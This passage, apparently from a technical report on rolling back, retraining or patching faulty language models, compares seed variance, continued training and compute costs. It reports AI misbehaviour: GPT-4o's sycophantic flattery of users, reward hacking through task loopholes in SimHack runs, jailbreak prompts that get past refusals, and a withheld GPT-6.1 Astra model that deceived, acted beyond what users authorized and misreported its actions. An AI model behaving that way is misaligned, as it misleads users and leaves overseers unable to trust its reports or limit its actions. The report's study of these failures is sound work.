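| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

Scores on the short tests vary most, partly because each question counts for more. Recent work with other models gives similar figures. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-weight model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three reinforcement-learning runs for each of several training setups. The standard deviation of programming scores was below half a point at 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion.

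A developer who repeats a full run can therefore expect roughly the same averages, unless something goes wrong during training. But suppose the old and rebuilt models each refuse 900 out of 1,000 harmful requests. If both fail on the same 100, the old safety test results still describe the new model well, but if they fail on different requests, the new model has up to 100 weaknesses that nobody has seen.

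### How a tiny difference spreads

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how small a change can send training in a different direction. They trained a small image-recognition network for a while, copied it, and slightly altered the weights of one copy. Then they trained both copies on the same images in the same order, with all other randomness removed.

The researchers tested whether the copies had reached different solutions by blending their final weights in various proportions and measuring how much worse the blends performed. If both copies have a loss of 0.1 and a half-and-half blend has a loss of 2.1, the "barrier" between them is at least 2. Copies that have reached much the same solution have almost no barrier between them.

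Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through, and after the halfway point only very large changes mattered. Rearranging the copies' units to match didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies hadn't just learned the same thing with their units in a different order.

Pretrained networks were far more stable than networks with random weights, so post-training from a stored base model starts from a more stable point than a full rebuild does. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language models BERT and OLMo saved at different points in pretraining, the later versions were sometimes less stable than the earlier ones.

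### Which requests a model refuses

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals, is the most direct test of what stays the same when a model is retrained from the same recipe. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safety training.) The researchers started with a public collection of base models with 1 billion weights each. The collection's developers had trained three models with different seeds on each of 25 data recipes, which differed in their pretraining text and filtering.

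Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training, using supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. They post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times, and a classifier labeled every answer as a refusal or not.

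Each model therefore had a refusal rate for every prompt, such as 18 out of 20. The researchers correlated these rates between each pair of models. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To correct for this, they divided each correlation by √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂), where *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ measure how consistent each model's rates are between two halves of its own answers. If the raw correlation is 0.930 and both values of *ρ* are 0.945, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

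| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with post-training examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe and pretraining seed, but separate pretraining runs (one data recipe only) | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different data recipes and different pretraining runs | 0.779 |

Replacing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. Models from the same base agreed more than models from separate pretraining runs in all 25 data recipes. The gap also appeared in smaller models and when post-training used different safety examples.

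The classifier often mistook refusals for compliance, which could have distorted the comparison, so two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the classifier on the same answers. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only four models, but classifier errors alone don't seem to explain the gap.

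Part of the 0.811 correlation only reflects the prompts, because nearly all models refuse the most blatant requests. On a subset of prompts where Chang and colleagues could remove most of this effect, the gap in correlation between models that share a base model and models that share only a data recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level. If one model complied 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation would still be 1. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) shows that the level can change with the fine-tuning seed alone. Five copies of a 1-billion-weight model, fine-tuned on the same data, had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found similar variation in cognitive biases. Some seeds gave scores near zero, and others gave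 much higher scores.

The data recipe had more influence on how often models failed than on which prompts they failed on. Chang and colleagues attributed about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, though these estimates are rough. Even so, one model is a poor guide to its recipe's overall failure rate. When they compared two data recipes using a single model from each, the ranking was the opposite of the one based on six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

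### Why keeping the seed adds little

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed to test whether the runs had disagreed because their seeds differed. If so, a developer could avoid the disagreement by recording the seed and reusing it. Both reruns began with the same weights as the original and used the text in the same order, but the researchers did not make the arithmetic deterministic.

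The reruns did about as well as the original runs on the usual measures, averaging 58.1 and 57.8 on ten tests, compared with 57.9 for the three original runs of that data recipe. But after identical post-training, the original and its reruns had a mean correlation of only 0.844 on the harmful prompts. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different seeds and 0.985 between models sharing a base. Keeping the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap. On harmless requests, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds.

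In two short test runs with the same seed on the same machine, nearly all groups of weights differed after one step, by about 0.00025% of their overall size. By step 100 the difference was about 2%. At the end of training, the two full reruns were 93.5% as far apart as runs with different seeds. In a related experiment, keeping only the starting weights or only the text order the same had no detectable effect on the correlation.

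These results come from one data recipe and two full reruns. They suggest that reusing a seed, such as the 42 recorded for Open-1B, reproduces a model's details only if the arithmetic also repeats exactly.

### What a stored base model preserves

Unlike Ana's and Ben's compiled programs, two language models trained from the same recipe can differ in ways that matter to users, even when their average scores are equal. A stored base checkpoint preserves much more of a model's detail than the recipe does. In this respect, comparing a checkpoint to a golden image is more accurate than comparing a training recipe to source code.

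*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in how much attention models give to each token. Agreement was 0.968 between base models and their post-trained versions, but 0.821 between models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers scored the two groups on texts of different lengths.

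For the developer whose model gives bad advice about a medicine, the starting point therefore affects how much safety testing to repeat. A rollback restores weights that the developer has already tested. Retraining from the stored base model would probably keep most of the old pattern of refusals, but the 0.984 figure is for post-training on the same examples in a different order, and removing the faulty batch might change the refusals more. After a full rebuild, the developer can't assume that the old safety results still apply.

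The old test prompts would still be useful. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model and tried them on another model trained from the same data recipe but in a different pretraining run. The prompts worked 93% as often on the second model as on the first. But a prompt that the old model always refused might work on the new one, so the developer also has to search for new weaknesses.

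A developer who retrains from a checkpoint must also be sure it is the right one. Before their main experiment, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2, starting from the base weights named in the model's documentation. The reproduction seemed to have worked, because their model's refusal rates were within 3 percentage points of those of Ai2's model on all seven sets of prompts.

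Prompt by prompt, however, the uncorrected correlation between the researchers' model and Ai2's was only 0.811, compared with 0.933 between two of the researchers' own post-training runs. The researchers compared the weights and found that Ai2 had started from a different saved version in the same repository. When they used that version, the correlation with Ai2's model rose to 0.949. They could not have found the mistake from average refusal rates alone. Recording a hash of the starting weights would have prevented it.

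Even a checkpoint closely related to the right one may not be good enough. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-weight model and trained each on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its earlier training. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six scored within about one point of each other on tests of refusal, ability and following instructions.

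The researchers then trained all the models with the same preference optimization, which made them refuse less. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained last on ordinary web text and by 24.0 in the copy trained last on text about safety. Similarly, the shop's two servers passed the same tests until the team installed the checkout page. The effect of the final text almost disappeared when that text made up only a few hundredths of a percent of pretraining, so it may be small for the last few steps of a long run.

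### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Chang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which might make models from the same checkpoint less alike because each learns from its own answers.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives some evidence of this from 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming tasks. The tasks had loopholes that let a model earn rewards without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. For each run, the study recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers used a loophole. Runs that started from the same model and used the same recipe reached this point at different steps. The median step for five runs differed from the median for five others by 23.5% on average. If a developer repeated such a run and stopped at the same step, one model might rely on the loophole while the other did not.

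Other behavior can also vary between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models with the same reward but different seeds. Their scores on a measure called the dependence gap were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who saw only one of these runs could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the reward.

But some apparent differences between training runs are only measurement noise. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a 0.5-billion-weight model five times with reinforcement learning and listed the mathematics problems that each version rarely solved. The lists differed, but testing a single version twice reproduced about 81% of the disagreement. Anyone comparing a retrained model with the original should therefore also test the original twice, to see how much its results vary between tests.

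The evidence also leaves the effect of model size unclear. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. If that trend continues, rebuilding a large commercial model might preserve more detail than rebuilding a small one. Chang and colleagues' results are inconclusive, since the gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Repeating their experiment at 7 billion weights would require several pretraining runs of about 15,000 GPU-hours each, based on the compute used for Madaan and colleagues' models.

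## Does retraining produce a better model than continuing, and what does it cost?

In 2019, OpenAI compared the two approaches on the same game-playing system. It had trained one version through ten months of changes to the code, the network and the game. After the changes were over, it trained a second version from random weights. The second version used about a fifth as much compute and won nearly every game against the first. The developers still thought they had been right to keep training the first version for so long.

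### OpenAI Five and its surgeries

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, learned the game by reinforcement learning, playing only against current and past versions of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. On April 13, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and a few days later it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

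The game and the network both kept changing during those ten months. The game's publisher released new versions with new items and rules. The engineers gave the network more information about each game, let it control actions that a fixed script had handled, and enlarged it from 44 million weights to 157 million. After many of these changes, the old weights no longer fitted the network. The safe response was to start again from random weights, but the changes came about every two weeks.

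So the engineers adapted the old weights and continued training, a procedure they called surgery. Suppose a unit in the network calculates 2*a* + 3*b* from two inputs, and the engineers want to add a third input, *c*, such as the time until a monster reappears. They make the unit calculate 2*a* + 3*b* + 0*c*. The result doesn't yet depend on *c*, so the system plays exactly as well as before. If *c* turns out to be useful, training moves its weight away from zero.

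Other changes needed more care. The engineers gradually raised the share of practice games that allowed a new action from none to all, because a badly used new action could disrupt everything else the system had learned. They also held the learning rate at zero for several hours after a surgery so that the optimizer state could adjust before the weights changed again.

OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries on OpenAI Five, and many others failed. One change moved OpenAI Five to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match with the world champions.

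Surgery worked well for adding parts but rarely for removing them, since removing weights usually changed how the system played. Obsolete inputs therefore stayed in the network, fixed at constant values. One leftover was a set of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member found that setting all 128 to zero produced a system that beat the unaltered one about 55% of the time. Random changes to the same numbers made it play worse, and the team couldn't explain why zero was special. The engineers knew where these numbers had come from but didn't know they were making the system lose games, and a complete record of changes wouldn't have shown this.

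### A fresh start at a fifth of the compute

After the match, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights. It used only the final version of the game, the network and the code. OpenAI measured the compute in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations a second for a whole day. OpenAI Five had used 770±50 of these units by the time of the match. Rerun used 150±5, and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped it. (The paper contains two end dates for Rerun, a month apart, so compute is a safer basis for comparison than time.)

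Rerun had a better training setup as well as fresh weights, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the weights. It trained at full size from the start, under one set of rules, with a simpler schedule of settings based on what the team had learned. The engineers had experimented with OpenAI Five's settings many times and later reversed some of the changes. They searched frantically for a better learning rate in the last few days before an August 2018 tournament, where OpenAI Five lost both its games. Still, the team reported that OpenAI Five had leveled off below the skill Rerun reached.

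Even the final recipe needed a change. When every item was available from the start, agents that began to use one called Divine Rapier got worse. A player who dies drops this item, and anyone, including an enemy, can pick it up. In the original, longer run, the engineers had introduced it only after they switched from rewarding each character for its own success to rewarding the whole team equally. They suspected that this order had prevented the problem. When they banned the item, the new agents kept improving. As with Traugott and Brown's software packages, the order of changes affected the result, and a specification of the final state didn't record that order.

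OpenAI defended continuing partly because it saved time. Restarting after each of twenty surgeries, at two months per run, would have taken 40 months instead of 10, although the team admitted that it would probably have made fewer changes. Continuing also meant that the engineers always had a strong agent, which they needed to test features that matter only in expert play. Most importantly, Rerun depended on code and settings that the team had worked out during the long run. The team saw little need for surgery when developers know the final setup in advance.

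Continued training produced a better agent. OpenAI reported in April 2019 that the version that played the champions had used eight times as much training compute as the version from the previous August's tournament, and won 99.9% of games against it.

The compute figures give a rough idea of how often a rebuild would have been worthwhile. The project used 770 units and had twenty surgeries, an average of one every 38.5 units. One rebuild takes 150 units, which is 19% of the project's compute and about as much as 3.9 of those intervals. If a team continues as usual and also rebuilds after every *n* changes, the rebuilds add about 3.9/*n* times the compute it would otherwise use.

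| When the team rebuilds | Rebuilds | Added compute | Total (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every change | 20 | 390% | 3,770 |
| After every fourth change | 5 | 97% | 1,520 |
| After every tenth change | 2 | 39% | 1,070 |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 19% | 920 |

On these figures, the best schedule is to continue training while the design is changing and rebuild once it has settled. Rebuilding after every fourth change would have roughly doubled the compute, and most of the rebuilt agents would have been out of date within weeks. The table probably overstates the compute needed for the early rebuilds, when the network was smaller and the standard to match was lower. The figures leave out the compute used to play the practice games, which was more than was used to adjust the weights.

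### Do old weights learn less well?

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested the effect of old weights separately, using image-recognition networks. They trained one network on half of a set of labeled pictures until it stopped improving, then continued training it on the full set. They trained another on the full set from random weights. Both kinds of network fitted the training pictures equally well, but the continued ones were often worse at recognizing new pictures. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer network trained with the Adam optimizer.

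| Set of pictures | Random start (%) | Continued (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |

With other learning rates and batch sizes, some continued networks caught up with fresh ones. But they needed about as much further training as a fresh network needed in total, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights, so they had effectively lost the results of their first round of training.

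Ash and Adams found a remedy they called "shrink and perturb". Before each new round of training, the program multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. If the multiplier is 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4 plus the noise. In their tests, this closed the accuracy gap between continuing and retraining from scratch, while keeping much of the time saved by continuing.

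A handicap from continued training can also take a long time to appear. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At every stage it trained on the old kinds as well as the new ones. At first it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same kinds. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower and many of its units had become almost inactive.

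Researchers call this loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn new things. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses old knowledge. Dohare and colleagues prevented it by continually resetting a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random starting values, which removed the gap with retraining. A developer might therefore be able to treat the problem without discarding the whole model.

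Language models lose plasticity too, though larger ones lose it later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding those that represent the vocabulary) on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Most of the models learned Vietnamese faster at first, but every model eventually got slower, the two smallest after one cycle and the 83-million-weight model after seven.

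The researchers fitted a formula to the point where the decline began:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

*P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a billion weights, *T* is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, but that model would be 22 times larger than the largest one tested. These estimates are roughly consistent with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, that study found worse fine-tuning results in billion-weight models after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but no consistent effect in 7-billion-weight models trained on 2 trillion.

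The decline also appeared in three small models that trained on all eight languages mixed together, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. This complicates the case for going back to a stored base model, because a base model at the end of a very long pretraining run may already have lost some plasticity. To avoid that, a developer would need an earlier checkpoint or a full rebuild. However, the measured changes were small, and the researchers compared each model only with earlier versions of itself. They didn't test whether a model starting from random weights would have learned Vietnamese better.

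*FIRE* (2026) includes a test of this kind on a small language model with 100 million weights. The researchers pretrained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained it on a mixture of those articles and other web text. Longer pretraining made the model do worse in the second stage, as loss of plasticity would suggest. But starting the second stage from random weights was even worse, because it discarded everything the model had learned. The best results came from adjusting the old weights just before the second stage, using a calculation that restores some plasticity while changing them as little as possible.

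In a more specialized test, starting from pretrained weights was a large advantage. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares pretrained and random starting weights on a reasoning task that gets harder as the model has to look more steps ahead. One pretrained model reached the same level as its random counterpart with about 53 times less compute, and another with about 117 times less, not counting the pretraining. The paper also estimates that the second model could learn to look at most about 324 steps ahead with pretrained weights and 120 with random ones.

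The image and language results probably differ because of how much each network had learned before the second stage. Ash and Adams's networks had trained on half of a small image dataset, and a fresh network could quickly learn the same things. A pretrained language model has learned from far more text than its developer could retrain on at each update.

### Adding new text without losing the old

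Developers often have a large amount of new text to add to a language model that has gone out of date. They can continue training the model on the new text or train a new one from scratch on the old and new text together. Continuing on new text alone makes the model forget some of what it learned. Developers usually reduce this forgetting with replay, which mixes some of the old text into the new.

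Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, compared continued training with retraining for a model with 10 billion weights. They pretrained one model on 300 billion tokens from an English collection, then continued for another 300 billion, mostly from a second English collection. They trained another model from scratch on 600 billion tokens from both collections. They measured each model's loss, where lower is better.

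| Method | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Continue with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Retrain on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With 5% replay, the continued model came close to the retrained one, and the update took half as much compute. The continued model was slightly worse on the old text and slightly better on the new. When the new text was German, a smaller model forgot much more and needed 25% replay to match the average loss of full retraining.

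Continuing also requires changing the learning rate. Developers normally lower it during pretraining, often to a tenth of its highest value. At that low rate the model learns slowly from new text, but raising the rate again makes it forget more. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the rate constant for most of training and lowering it only when a finished model is needed. For the next update, the developer can return to a checkpoint from just before the rate fell.

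They mention that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did something similar. It went back to a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 from before the learning rate fell and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay. The new model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. DeepSeek retrained from a checkpoint to make learning easier, not to remove a fault.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared continuing with retraining over a much longer series of updates in *TiC-LM*. They divided eleven years of web pages into 114 monthly collections and trained models with 3 billion weights. They trained one model on the collection from May 2013 and updated it for each later month. For comparison, they trained a new model from scratch about every two years on all the pages available by then, for a total of seven models and 1.16 trillion tokens.

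The best continued model for web pages used 440 billion tokens, about 2.6 times fewer than the retrained series. Half of the text in each update came from earlier months. The continued model predicted older pages about as well as the retrained series, and current pages better. Part of its advantage on current pages came from being updated monthly, while a retrained model could be almost two years out of date.

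The retrained models did better on some other tests, including the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library. On 22 general tests, the last retrained model averaged 50.6%, compared with 49.3% for the continued model that did best on web pages and 50.1% for the best continued model of any kind. It was trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as either continued model.

The 2.6-fold saving in compute applies to a developer who wants an up-to-date model throughout the eleven years. A developer who only wanted good general scores in July 2024 could have trained once, at the end, with less compute. As with OpenAI Five, continuing was most useful in the period before the final model. But each monthly update used at most about 3 billion tokens, so a rebuild took more compute than 70 updates, compared with four average intervals for OpenAI Five. The less compute updates take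 relative to a rebuild, the longer a developer can reasonably wait before rebuilding.

The right amount of replay depends on the subject. In Li and colleagues' tests, replay improved results on mathematics and NumPy, where old pages are still useful. It worsened them on PyTorch, a newer library that changes quickly, because the model trained more on pages written before PyTorch existed.

More recent work has improved replay without comparing it with full retraining. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for models of up to 6 billion weights that were trained on several sets of text in turn. For the largest model, average loss was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. *When to Review* (2026) uses a scheduling method from flashcard programs to choose which old examples to repeat. This method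 recovered 5 to 37 percentage points of the accuracy on old knowledge that models lost when they continued training without replay.

In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) continued training a 15-billion-weight model with carefully chosen data and learning rates, which improved its average accuracy by 9% compared with continuing on its old data. The figure doesn't show how retraining would have compared.

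Replay also reduces a practical advantage of continuing, which is that it doesn't strictly require the original data. Without that data, the model will probably forget more. To use replay, the developer has to store old text, know what is in it, and check that using it is still allowed. If the developer in the medicine example replayed a random sample of its old post-training data, it could train the model on the faulty examples again.

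### When a fresh start catches up

A pretrained model starts ahead of a random one, but it may then improve more slowly. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 training runs. In one set of experiments, they pretrained small models on ordinary web text and continued on computer code or mathematics. If *D*₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and *D*₂ the number in the second, the final loss on the new material closely followed this formula:

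*L* = *A* × *D*₁^(−*α*₁) × *D*₂^(−*α*₂ + *α*₃ log *D*₁) + *E*

*A*, *E* and the three *α*s are positive constants fitted to the results. The factor *D*₁^(−*α*₁) shrinks as pretraining gets longer, so the second stage starts from a lower loss. But *D*₁ also appears in the exponent of *D*₂, where a larger *D*₁ makes the loss fall more slowly as new text is added. Suppose that exponent is −0.10 after short pretraining and −0.06 after long pretraining. Using ten times as much new text would then remove 21% of the reducible loss (the part above *E*) in the first case and 13% in the second.

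According to the formula, longer pretraining lowers the final loss only while *α*₁ is greater than *α*₃ log *D*₂. With a small amount of new text, the model with more pretraining ends with a lower loss. Its advantage shrinks as the amount of new text grows, and eventually a less trained model, or even a randomly initialized one, would do better. Liew and Kato use the formula to estimate when a developer should start from scratch, though they caution that it has limits at extremely large token counts.

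Correcting advice about one medicine takes very little new text, so a full rebuild would be hard to justify on these grounds. A rebuild is easier to justify when a developer plans to add trillions of tokens that differ from the original ones.

### What each option costs

A common estimate of the number of operations in training is 6 × weights × tokens. The program performs about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. We can use this formula to estimate the computation in each stage of training a typical recent model. For example, a model with 7 billion weights that goes through the same three stages of pretraining as Olmo 3 would process about 6.05 trillion tokens in all.

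The GPU-hours in the table assume the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured for the ordinary PyTorch version of Open-1B's training, which works out to about 227 trillion operations a second on each H100 GPU. Other clusters may be considerably faster or slower.

| Where training restarts | Tokens before post-training | Petaflop/s-days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 6.05 trillion | 2,940 | 311,000 |
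| End of initial pretraining | 150 billion | 73 | 7,700 |
| End of midtraining | 50 billion | 24 | 2,600 |
| Finished base model | None | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the developer then has to repeat post-training. By the same estimate, supervised fine-tuning takes about 51 GPU-hours per billion tokens. Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the formula gives, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns from. For OpenAI Five, only about 30% of the spending went on the GPUs that adjusted the weights, with another 30% on GPUs that chose the moves, 30% on the computers that ran the games, and 10% on everything else.

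The table also leaves out failed runs, staff time and new safety tests, which would be most extensive after a full rebuild. A developer that required bit-exact results across different hardware would pay several times more.

On 1,000 GPUs, the full rebuild would take about 13 days, not counting post-training. Starting from the end of initial pretraining would take less than eight hours. By Tkachenko's figures, Stitch Fix could replace its servers in 15 to 26 minutes, so the full rebuild would take roughly a thousand times as long. The model has 7 billion weights, which is small for a commercial model.

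The compute needed therefore depends heavily on which stored checkpoint the developer starts from. One full rebuild takes as much compute as returning to the end of initial pretraining and repeating the later pretraining stages about 40 times. The developer in the medicine example could start even later, from the finished base model, because the fault arose in post-training. It would then have to repeat post-training and redo every later improvement it wanted to keep.

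## When a released model is faulty, should it be rolled back, retrained or patched?

When its newest ChatGPT model flattered people too much, OpenAI started with the quickest remedy and moved on to slower ones that dealt with more of the problem. Late on Sunday, April 27, 2025, it rewrote part of ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began putting the previous model back. It then worked on its training methods and tests to prevent the same fault in the next model.

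Other developers have much the same choices. In the table below, "patching" means changing the current model or its instructions instead of going back to an earlier state.

| Remedy | What it needs | How long it takes | What it removes | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the system prompt | A description of the bad behavior | Hours | The behavior, when the model follows the instruction | The fault in the weights |
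| Patch the weights | Examples of the right behavior | Hours or days | The behavior on prompts like the examples | The fault on other prompts |
| Rollback | An earlier model without the fault | About a day for ChatGPT | Every change since the earlier model | Older faults |
| Retraining from a checkpoint | A clean checkpoint, the recipe, and the point where the fault entered | Depends on how far back the checkpoint is | The effect of the faulty data or setting | The same fault, if the model also learned it elsewhere |

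### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it gave people pleasing answers instead of honest ones. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

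The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The change to the system prompt reduced the harm in the meantime.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early explanation was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Similarly, the shop's two software packages each worked alone but caused a fault when combined.

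A rollback undoes all the changes at once, so OpenAI could stop the harm before it knew which change had caused it. But users also lost the fresher data and the work on memory, even if neither had contributed to the fault.

The rollback also did not correct the tests that had let the update through. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. So the earlier version was known to be better, but nobody had shown that it was free of the fault. OpenAI described it only as more balanced, and said it would add sycophancy tests and keep working on the training.

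The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the second account to "a good outage postmortem", the report that operators write after a service fails. In that account, OpenAI explains that each major GPT-4o update involves new post-training, which begins with a pretrained base model. If every update starts from a base model, the company was already retraining from a checkpoint, and a later version would not inherit the sycophantic weights. The account doesn't specify whether all the updates used the same base.

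### When there is nothing good to go back to

OpenAI noticed the fault within days, so the previous model was still recent. The developer in the medicine example finds the fault months after release. If it has published three more versions in that time, all trained on the faulty batch, the last clean model may be a year old. That model may lack later safety improvements and may not work with tools that customers now depend on.

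Rolling back may not remove a fault in the base model, because every release made from that base may share it. Similarly, if a patient asks a company to delete medical records that it has used in training for three years, every model it stored during that time may contain some trace of them. A developer that publishes its weights can roll back its own service but can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

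A fault is easiest to deal with before release, while the old model is still running. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

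Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope of what the user had authorized, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done. These failures were more serious because the new model was also more independent, and a model that works for hours without supervision needs to do both.

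Users kept GPT-6 Astra, so they lost nothing they already had. The 2026 decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, in its 2025 account, to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when other measurements looked good. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely the halted model was to cause harm.

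Withholding a model postpones the choice between retraining and patching it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but not the whole 6.1 series, since its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short personal note on the Journal's report, says that OpenAI would use the same base model for further research. The note is weak evidence, and it doesn't connect that base with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in November, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is a patched GPT-6.1 Astra, a retrained one, or built on a different base. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the place to check.

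### Counting the steps to repeat

To retrain from a checkpoint, a developer has to know when the fault first affected the weights. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, numbered from 1, and the program saves a checkpoint after every 10,000 steps. The engineers find the first faulty text in the batch for step 60,000.

The checkpoint labeled 60,000 is unusable because the program saved it just after step 60,000 had adjusted the weights using the faulty text. The last clean checkpoint is 50,000, so the developer has to repeat steps 50,001 to 100,000, half the run. If the faulty text had come one step later, the 60,000 checkpoint would have been clean and the developer would have had to repeat only 40,000 steps.

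If the fault enters at step *f* of a training run of *T* steps, and the run saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, the last clean checkpoint is at step *k* × ⌊(*f* − 1)/*k*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Retraining from there repeats *T* − *k* × ⌊(*f* − 1)/*k*⌋ steps.

| First faulty step | Checkpoints kept | Last clean checkpoint | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,001 | Every 10,000 steps | 60,000 | 40,000 |
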